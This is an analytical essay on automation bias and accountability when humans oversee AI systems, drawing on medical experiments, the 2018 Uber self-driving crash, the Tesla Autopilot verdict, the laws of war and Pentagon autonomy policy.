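A common proposal is to have the system show its reasons so that reviewers can spot bad ones. In *Black Box Warfare*, participants who saw more of the information behind a recommendation no longer preferred human analysts to the AI. The abstract describes this as promoting more thoughtful evaluation, but the shift is an improvement only if the AI's recommendations deserved more trust.

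Results from medicine suggest that the form of the explanation matters. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a deliberately biased AI model, and according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested doctors on rare blood disorders, first alone, then with a language model's answer, then with its written reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, its reasoning did not help them recover. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which compared several styles of explanation in radiology, reported that doctors were better at finding and correcting the model's errors when it set out the reasoning behind its diagnosis.

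Sánchez offers a hypothesis that could explain some of this disagreement. When software draws a box on a colonoscopy screen, the doctor can check that spot by looking at it. A chatbot's argument for a diagnosis takes nearly as much work to check as making the diagnosis from scratch. By this reasoning, an explanation should help when it refers to evidence the reviewer can examine separately, such as a shadow on the scan, but do little when the reviewer can only judge whether the argument sounds plausible. "Flagged because of vehicle traffic" would help the duty officer if there were a photograph in which to count the vehicles.

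Explanations can also make misplaced trust more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found this effect when explanations were too simple or took too much effort to follow, especially among people who knew little about AI.

### What makes reviewers better

The best-measured remedy comes from a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six fictional patients with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on the average of three other language models' ratings of the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

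A gain of that size would make up about half of the loss in the Pakistani trial, if the two trials are comparable. The trial that tested the traffic light did not separate its effect from that of the accuracy figure. The light also works only if the other models don't share ChatGPT's mistake. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so the three other models were unlikely to make the same ones. A mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself might come from training data similar to that of the other models, and then the light could turn green for a wrong answer.

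Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation first. Doctors did so too, most strongly when the recommendation came with an explanation. The article doesn't give the size of the effect. Participants in the West Point experiment always answered before receiving advice, which may be one reason so few of them followed it when it was wrong. Answering first takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task instead of checking a finished answer. It also doesn't stop people from sticking with a wrong first answer, as the cadets seem to have done.

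The evidence that training helps people catch AI mistakes is weaker than the popularity of training suggests. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets, who are all taught about AI, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. But the cadets also differed from the civilians in many other ways, and they answered three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the training was responsible. In Pakistan, doctors could still be misled after 20 hours of training. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which doctors seemed to gain more from chatbots after AI training. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to give faulty advice to one group that had taken the course and another that had not.

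More time should help, and Horowitz and Kahn treat the harmful effect of time pressure as well established. But these recent experiments don't show how much extra time helps. The West Point researchers varied the time limit along with how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time is hard to isolate.

Feedback has a different problem, because what reviewers learn from it depends on which cases they happen to see. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw ten correct suggestions in a row and learned to trust a system that was then wrong 30 percent of the time. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer of a very good system may go weeks without seeing it fail. Accurate feedback would then teach the reviewer that checking is a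 waste of time, although checking will matter when the system does fail.

### Whether professionals do better at work

These experiments may underrate professionals. Participants read about fictional patients and cannot question them or order another test, and a wrong answer harms nobody. The researchers plant far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, 12 in 40 for the mammograms and three in six for the chatbots. Some participants are not yet professionals, such as the cadets, who have ten seconds to look at a drawing of an aeroplane and work without the staff that a targeting officer has.

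Some evidence supports the objection. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and the very experienced aneurysm readers ignored false alarms completely. The most impressive results for people working with AI also come from real practice. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and their image-reading workload fell by 44 percent. They correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women, the same share as in ordinary screening, so they did not raise more false alarms.

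That trial compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not. It did not plant errors or test the AI alone, so its results cannot show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. A hospital could get much better results with a good AI system even if its doctors were poor at noticing the system's mistakes.

Experimental conditions can also make participants seem better at catching mistakes than they would be in ordinary work. Participants know that someone is studying them, they are not at the end of a night shift, and they have many chances to become suspicious of an AI that is wrong half the time. In ordinary work, errors are rarer and reviewers have other things to do. Experiments with planted errors are therefore better evidence that reviewers can be misled than of how often they will be.

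Hospitals have provided at least one real-world test of what professionals notice without help. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. The program warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. The doctors who received the alerts were qualified, were treating real patients and had strong reasons to care. But as Sánchez points out, they saw the alerts one patient at a time, much as the duty officer sees one building.

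## The Tempe self-driving crash and the blame placed on one operator

The doctors and cadets in these experiments knew when they had a decision to make, but someone who watches an automatic system for hours must first notice that one is needed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the operator of an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, noticed too late, and the car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road.

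### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and driving software. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and could take over at any moment by braking or steering. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

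| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes label to unknown object, predicts no movement | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes label to bicycle, soon predicts travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes label to unknown object, plans to steer around it | Looking down |
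| 1.2 | Changes label to bicycle, predicts a collision, holds back braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. After each new label, it usually treated the object as stationary. A person watching for two seconds would have seen someone walking steadily across the road.

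When the software finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency brakes, but Uber disabled them whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its factory system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

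### The operator's job

Vasquez's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for 34 percent of the time it was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no activity then. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

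The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made the recording easier, so that it could run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that this left the driver without a second person to help watch the road and remind them of their duties. The driver also sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

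Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the others.

Uber had also trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated people crossing in the middle of the road. The company therefore expected people to cross this way, and relied on its operators to handle a hazard its software was not designed to predict.

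### One person in court

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so a neighbouring county's attorney reviewed the case. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the Uber corporation and returned the case for a decision on other charges. The letter does not give reasons or discuss individual managers. Meyer (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash.

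Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 (Newsday, 2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, and that a crash had only been a matter of time.

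### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed when a system they had limited control over fails. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that sent cooling water to the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, and the indirect reading they used was misleading. Early news coverage still focused on human error. By contrast, technicians using the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, mostly escaped blame. The machine's display had indicated that no dose was delivered, and by the time the public learned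 of the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has worked out the causes. Soon after the Tempe crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the operator, Vasquez. Vasquez was later the only person convicted over Herzberg's death.

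Elish's idea fits the NTSB investigation less well. In her account, people go on treating the technology as faultless, but the NTSB published a long list of faults in Uber's software and management, and Uber changed both. The NTSB says it does not assign blame, but it did name the operator's inattention as the "probable cause" of the crash. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight. A reader who saw only the probable cause could easily have taken the crash for one person's mistake.

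### How much blame was fair

Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition suggests. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not have learned that it was friendly by watching their screen more closely, but Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by watching the road. She also knew about the phone ban and had practised for pedestrians crossing in the middle of the road. If blame requires control and knowledge, she had control, and she was largely responsible for not knowing that Herzberg was there.

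Vasquez's defenders can reasonably point to the demands of the job. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of continuous driving. In experiments that Bainbridge cited, people could watch a source where little happened for only half an hour. The comparison is rough, because a city street is more eventful than a gauge. But the NTSB judged humans to be "very poor" at watching automation for failures, and noted that they get worse when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times.

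That history may explain why watching a show seemed safe to her, but it doesn't excuse her doing so. The stream began a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she was not already worn down by hours of monitoring that evening. The NTSB describes her behaviour as both a deliberate distraction and a typical effect of complacency about automation, and both descriptions seem right.

A careful operator would probably have saved Herzberg, but Uber's programme would have been unsafe even with careful operators. Suppose an operator never touches a phone but still loses concentration 5 percent of the time, in lapses long enough to miss a hazard. That operator would miss about one in every 20 dangerous situations that the software mishandled, and across a fleet of test cars, somebody would eventually get hurt. Vasquez was responsible for what she did that night, but Uber was responsible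 for a system that depended on operators never losing concentration.

Uber's managers also had months to think about that risk, and they knew operators used their phones. Most of the changes the company made after the crash required no new science. It put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also solved the radar problem, so the Volvo's emergency brakes could stay on. It tested these changes at no more than 25 mph, so they may not have worked as well at the 45 mph allowed in Tempe.

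Uber could deserve more blame without Vasquez deserving less. If two people carelessly leave a gate open and a child wanders out, each may deserve as much blame as if they had acted alone. Three years of probation seems a defensible sentence for watching a show while in charge of an experimental car. It is harder to defend prosecuting none of the people who designed her job. Uber had no dedicated safety manager at the time, and its head of operations filled that role without experience in safety management. Naming a senior official who must answer for a system, as some proposals would require, might have made that gap harder to ignore.

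### A Florida jury divides the fault

A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, as one did after a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

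Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025), but in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that jurors awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

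Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, listed the case as pending in its latest update on 9 July 2026. The Chamber argues that the verdict would create a duty to fit cars with features that are not standard. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

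The Washington Legal Foundation, another supporter of the appeal, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Whatever Florida law says, this is a weak argument about fairness, because a company can have a smaller share of the responsibility for a crash and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation separately denies that Tesla behaved that badly.

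Much of the contrast with Tempe comes from legal procedure. A criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty and cannot assign anyone one-third of the fault. Because Uber settled, no civil jury divided the responsibility for Herzberg's death. A jury would have had good reasons to give Uber a larger share than Tesla received. Tesla had sold its car to a private driver, whereas Uber employed Vasquez, set her hours, decided that she would work alone and had a camera pointed at her. But Uber also paid her to watch the road, so her own duty was clearer than McGee's.

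### Soldiers in the same position

Soldiers have even less say over their working conditions than a test driver, who can resign. In *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, Devitt (2022) considers who is responsible when soldiers working with AI harm civilians. "Bad apples" kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples" have lost the capacity to be responsible for what they do. "Cooked apples" are decent soldiers whose military puts them in a position where they cannot make good decisions. Afterwards, others blame them unfairly or they blame themselves, which can cause lasting psychological harm.

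Devitt's conditions for fair blame amount to control and knowledge, but ignorance doesn't excuse people who kept themselves uninformed. An officer who approved names from Lavender without access to the intelligence behind them might be excused, but one who could have requested it and chose not to would have a weaker excuse.

Devitt treats Vasquez as a warning for armed forces and describes her as "cooked", because the sustained attention Uber expected is unrealistic. Researchers have studied this problem since the Second World War, when British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. But Vasquez is a poor example by Devitt's own conditions, because looking at a phone was one way of keeping herself uninformed. Devitt also writes that a judge found her solely liable, but no judge ruled on how to divide the blame. A prosecutor cleared Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty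 four years later.

Devitt's military example is the American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with measures that included reprimands, retraining and removal from command. Devitt complains that nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. Those disciplined included a general, not only aircrew, but the charity never got an answer when it asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible.

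To find such problems before a system enters service, Devitt suggests asking operators at which points in a decision they felt responsible, free to use their own judgement and able to act.

### When software narrows the choice

An experiment with a simulated delivery drone suggests that the answers could be misleading. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee the drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some people, an AI aid left all six available. For others, it greyed out unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always among those left, except in the last round, when every action led to a crash.

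People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups did, and felt that they knew less and had less influence on the outcome. They made better decisions, almost inevitably, because the aid had removed every wrong action. They could still reject the remaining action, but that would not have saved the drone. Across all groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

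Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. But nobody could have prevented the crash in the last round, however many options they had. Participants with more than one option may have felt responsible partly because of real mistakes they made in earlier rounds, which those with one option had little chance to make. The experiment measured only how responsible participants felt, not whether they deserved blame.

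Whether an overseer deserves blame depends on what the aid let them do and know. If it offers one action and that action fails, it would be unfair to blame the overseer for choosing it, unless they had a safe way to stop the system and reason to use it. If it offers two, blame depends on whether the overseer had enough information to tell them apart. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could add a useless second option just to make the overseer seem responsible. An accident investigator would then find a record of the overseer making a choice, although the software had in effect made it for them.

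An aid can also make blame fairer by giving the overseer a real chance to act. The alert Vasquez got came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system that Uber had switched off would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact. If Vasquez had kept looking at her phone after that warning, she would have had much less of an excuse.

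## What the laws of war and Pentagon rules ask of a commander

Vasquez was prosecuted in an ordinary criminal court for failing to watch the road. A commander who approves a strike is subject to the laws of war, which allow soldiers to kill but require the people who plan attacks to check what they are attacking. These laws have separate tests for whether an attack was lawful and whether the person who ordered it committed a crime, so a commander who trusts a wrong recommendation in good faith can order an unlawful attack without being guilty of a crime.

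### The duty to check a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 52, a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, counts as civilian if its use is in doubt.

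The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these laws, treats the duty of precaution as customary law, which generally binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC applies the duty to decision support systems, in comments on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. It says that people must make the legal judgements, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and that technical indicators cannot replace those judgements.

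The ICRC does not object to commanders using such software. The law requires commanders to assess information from all available sources, and a well-designed system could help with that. But the ICRC considers relying on a single system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target "unlikely to satisfy this obligation".

It also recommends that users be able to understand and challenge the system's output. This means knowing the system's abilities and limits in the circumstances where they use it, including its built-in assumptions, which is close to knowing how it tends to fail. Users should also have time to deliberate and a way to check the output against another source.

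Holland Michel's report explains why this gets harder when one system takes over several steps. If one analyst identifies the vehicles outside a building, a second judges who is using them and a third proposes a weapon, each can object to the others' work. When software does all three jobs, the officer sees only a proposed strike and can only decide whether to trust the software. Such a user may be "willing, yet simply unable to engage meaningfully" with the output.

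The law does not define "feasible" precisely, but states usually take it to mean what is practically possible at the time, considering both military and humanitarian needs. A Patriot crew with a minute to act can feasibly do very little. It is less clear whether a shortage of time excuses commanders who created it themselves. Speed can have military value, because an enemy will move its weapons once the bombing starts. But if planning 1,000 strikes in a day could excuse skipping the checks, any army could weaken its duty by working faster.

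The ICRC notes that militaries already recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of a gradual decline in civilian protection as states come to accept less human judgement.

### A commander who believed the software

A commander approves a strike on a building that software has labelled a weapons store with 90 percent confidence. The building is a bakery, and the strike kills six people. The commander honestly believed the label.

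Whether the commander complied with Article 57 depends on what else the commander could have done. If a drone was free to watch the building for ten minutes and nobody asked for it, the commander probably broke the duty to verify. If there was no drone, no recent photograph and nobody nearby to call, the commander may have done everything feasible, although the doubt about the building could still have been a reason not to strike. A breach makes the commander's state responsible under international law but is not automatically a crime.

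The main text on criminal guilt is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. It makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the person must be aware of the relevant facts and must either mean to cause the result or be aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". This commander meant to destroy weapons and did not know about the bakery, so the charge would fail. Article 32 confirms that a mistake of fact excuses a person if it removes the required state of mind, even if the mistake was unreasonable. A careless commander therefore has the same defence as a careful one, though judges are less likely to believe that an absurd mistake was sincere.

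The commander did know that about one label in ten was wrong, but the court's judges have generally read Article 30 as requiring more than knowledge of a risk. The case against someone who approves many strikes would be stronger. If each of 100 strikes has an independent 10 percent chance of hitting the wrong target, the chance that all 100 hit the right one is about one in 38,000. A prosecutor could argue that a person who approves them all knows that some will hit civilians in the ordinary course of events. A defence lawyer would answer that the crime is directing an attack at civilians, and that the commander aimed every attack at a supposed weapons store. Lavender's reported error rate would raise the same dispute about the officers who approved its wide use.

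Article 28 makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or "should have known" about those crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This covers carelessness about subordinates' crimes, but a wrong label on a map is not a crime. If the staff who prepared the strike also believed the building held weapons, they are innocent for the same reason as the commander, and there was no crime for the commander to discover. The article would apply if, for example, analysts knowingly passed off homes as weapons stores and the commander ignored complaints about it.

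Other courts have accepted less than full knowledge. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it without justification. National military law can require even less, as in the US, where negligent dereliction of duty is an offence, though a much lesser one than a war crime.

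| What the commander did | Duty to verify | Guilty under Article 30? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked recent drone video, which also suggested a weapons store | Probably met | No | No |
| Relied on the software alone, with no warning of faults and a drone free | Probably broken | No | Probably not |
| Relied on it alone after warnings that it was often wrong | Broken | Probably not | Probably |
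| Approved the strike after learning that the building was a bakery | Broken | Yes | Yes |

If commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, as CNN's sources said, their case most resembles that of the commander who relied on the software after being warned. A conviction could depend on which court heard the case. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the International Criminal Court, though the court claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member.

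### The responsibility gap argument

A person can be innocent in law and still deserve moral blame. Two philosophers have argued that nobody deserves even moral blame for some of the harm machines cause. Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns as it operates, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so neither has the control that would make it fair to blame them. He concludes that society must either give up these machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

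Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. It argues that if programmers warned the army that a weapon might choose the wrong targets, it is unfair to blame them when it does, and equally unfair to blame a commander for the choices of a weapon that decides for itself. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong. More recently, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the weapons' opacity and unpredictability would make it hard to hold individual operators or developers accountable.

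Matthias and Sparrow had in mind machines that act by themselves. With a decision support system a person does press the button, so an argument for a gap has to rest more on what that person could know. With its assumptions spelled out, it might run as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a death only if they had control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody can foresee which particular mistakes a trained system will make.
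3. Foreseeing that it will make some mistakes is not enough for blame.
4. Choosing to use such a system is not itself a fault.
5. The system cannot deserve blame.
6. So nobody deserves blame for a death that one of its mistakes causes.
7. If nobody deserves blame for a death, nobody answers for it.
8. So nobody answers for the death.

Few people dispute the fifth premise. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, quote an old IBM training manual on this point: "a computer can never be held accountable". Critics usually challenge three of the other premises.

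**Blind reliance is reckless.** This reply denies premise 3, that foreseeing some mistakes is not enough. A driver who speeds past a school cannot foresee which child will step into the road, but is plainly to blame for hitting one. An officer who knows the software is often wrong and approves its targets without checking them is in a similar position. The reply is less convincing when errors are rare. Recklessness means taking an unjustified risk, and every source of intelligence is sometimes wrong, so somebody still has to decide what error rate makes reliance unjustified.

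**Using a tool one cannot judge is a fault.** This reply denies premise 4 and moves the blame from the strike to an earlier choice, as with John, who threw away the instruction booklet before he pressed the button. Commanders might be tempted into that choice because, as *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) describes, confidence scores and procedures can work as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel a killing was technically authorised and not really theirs. The reply applies better to the senior people who choose a system than to a junior officer ordered to use it. It also faces the problem of many hands if a hundred officials each had a small part in buying, testing and approving the system.

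**The state answers even if no individual does.** This reply accepts that nobody may deserve blame but denies premise 7, that nobody then answers for the death. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if no soldier had a guilty mind, and may have to pay compensation for violations. This responsibility is hard to enforce because the state often holds the evidence and may refuse to release it, as the Pentagon has done with its Minab findings.

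**Compensation does not require blame.** This also denies premise 7. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. The United States has made condolence payments to families in Iraq and Afghanistan without admitting fault. Such payments can reach families without a long argument about who knew what. But they do not identify a person who can justly be held responsible, as Sparrow asked, and small payments give an army little reason to change its methods.

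In the known cases, premises 3 and 4 look weak. Officers reportedly knew that about one Lavender name in ten was wrong, and commanders reportedly had warnings before Minab. People may be at fault, but they are hard to hold accountable because criminal law requires them to have known so much and because militaries keep the records secret.

The argument applies better when a well-tested system with an excellent record fails in a way no test had suggested, after a commander has made every feasible check. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same is true when a careful scout makes an honest mistake, so if this is a gap in responsibility, AI did not create it. AI could still widen the gap by replacing scouts, who can be blamed when they are careless, with software, which can never be blamed.

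### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The US military's main policy on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which revises a directive first issued in 2012. It says a weapon's design must allow the people who command and operate it to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

The phrase does not require a person to approve every target. In 2018 the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons and situations. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has switched them on. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review,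 and a Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to qualify.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Flexibility is useful because a rule strict enough for a planned strike on a building could prevent a ship's crew from stopping a missile. But flexibility also makes violations hard to prove. A commander who gave a target 20 seconds can say that was appropriate, and the directive contains no figure or test for checking that claim.

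The directive may not cover decision-support software at all. It applies to weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets, and expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Maven recommends a target and supplies coordinates, but a separate missile carries out the strike. Software so closely tied to an attack is arguably part of the weapon system, but the directive's text does not settle the question. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), written by a US Army lawyer, identifies AI in target development as a regulatory gap. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon had used many such systems to plan strikes in Iran. He thought Congress was now asking for some governance of those systems too.

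The directive does address AI, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* comes close to concluding that it ignores AI altogether. The directive requires realistic testing of weapons that contain AI, and designs that can withstand deception by an enemy. The same image classifier could therefore be subject to these requirements in an armed drone but not when an analyst uses it, although a wrong label can kill the same people in either case.

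### How much understanding the directive requires

The directive does require understanding, but it places most of the duty on organisations. The armed services must set up training so that operators and commanders "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. They must certify that operators are trained, and give them controls that a trained person can readily understand. "Relevant personnel" must also be able to explain and audit the technology and its data sources, but these could be engineers far from the operator.

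A commander can meet these requirements without knowing how a neural network turns a picture into a label. "Capabilities and limitations" roughly means the system's failure pattern, and it is sensible to require commanders to know that. But these passages do not require the person who approves a target to know why the system recommended it, or to have separate evidence about it. They also do not set a standard for how well a commander must know the limitations. Either a short course or months of exercises in which the system fails in unexpected ways could satisfy the wording.

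The directive is also easier to change than a law. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The 2023 wording was in force when he signed. The memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. It also orders standard testing methods and a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limits.

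These orders could help commanders understand their tools, but the memorandum's main aim is to speed up adoption, including by giving national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". Replacing models faster makes their failure patterns harder to learn, because experience with an old model may not apply to the new one. The memorandum also states commanders remain accountable, but that passage is about free speech, privacy and the civil liberties of Americans. It does not address civilians in a country the United States is bombing.

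### Whether approval is enough

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that holds hearings but does not write laws, held a hearing that day titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The hearing notice lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre.

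One of the five, Joe Chapa, had already asked people to stop using the phrase "human in the loop". DiNapoli draws on his work to explain the problem with the phrase. Whether a person is in the loop depends on which process the loop covers. A driver who sets and cancels the cruise control takes part in driving the car, but only watches the process that adjusts its speed. Likewise, a pilot who tells an unmanned aircraft which kind of attack to carry out could be in the loop or outside it.

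DiNapoli's other complaint, which matters more for the duty officer, is that the phrase sets no threshold for how much a person must contribute. An officer who glances at a name and one who spends a day reading the intelligence behind it are both in the loop. The phrase also encourages policymakers to add a person at the end of the process and overlook what people did earlier, when they chose the data, tested the system or set its limits. DiNapoli would replace it with a standard of meaningful human control, applied at several stages.

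Small Wars Journal (2026) extends this idea in a way that critics of autonomous weapons would resist. It questions why another person must click "approve" in the final second when a commander has already set the area, the kinds of target, the confidence threshold and the conditions for aborting. That person may have been awake for 18 hours and have only seconds to respond, so the click can become a formality.

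This is a good argument against counting the click as a safeguard, but a weaker one for removing it, because the commander had to set the limits before knowing what the software would find. A threshold of 90 percent will not protect a bakery that the software scores at 95. The commander's earlier judgement is most useful when the commander has good evidence of how the system performs in that area and someone can still stop an attack if new information arrives.

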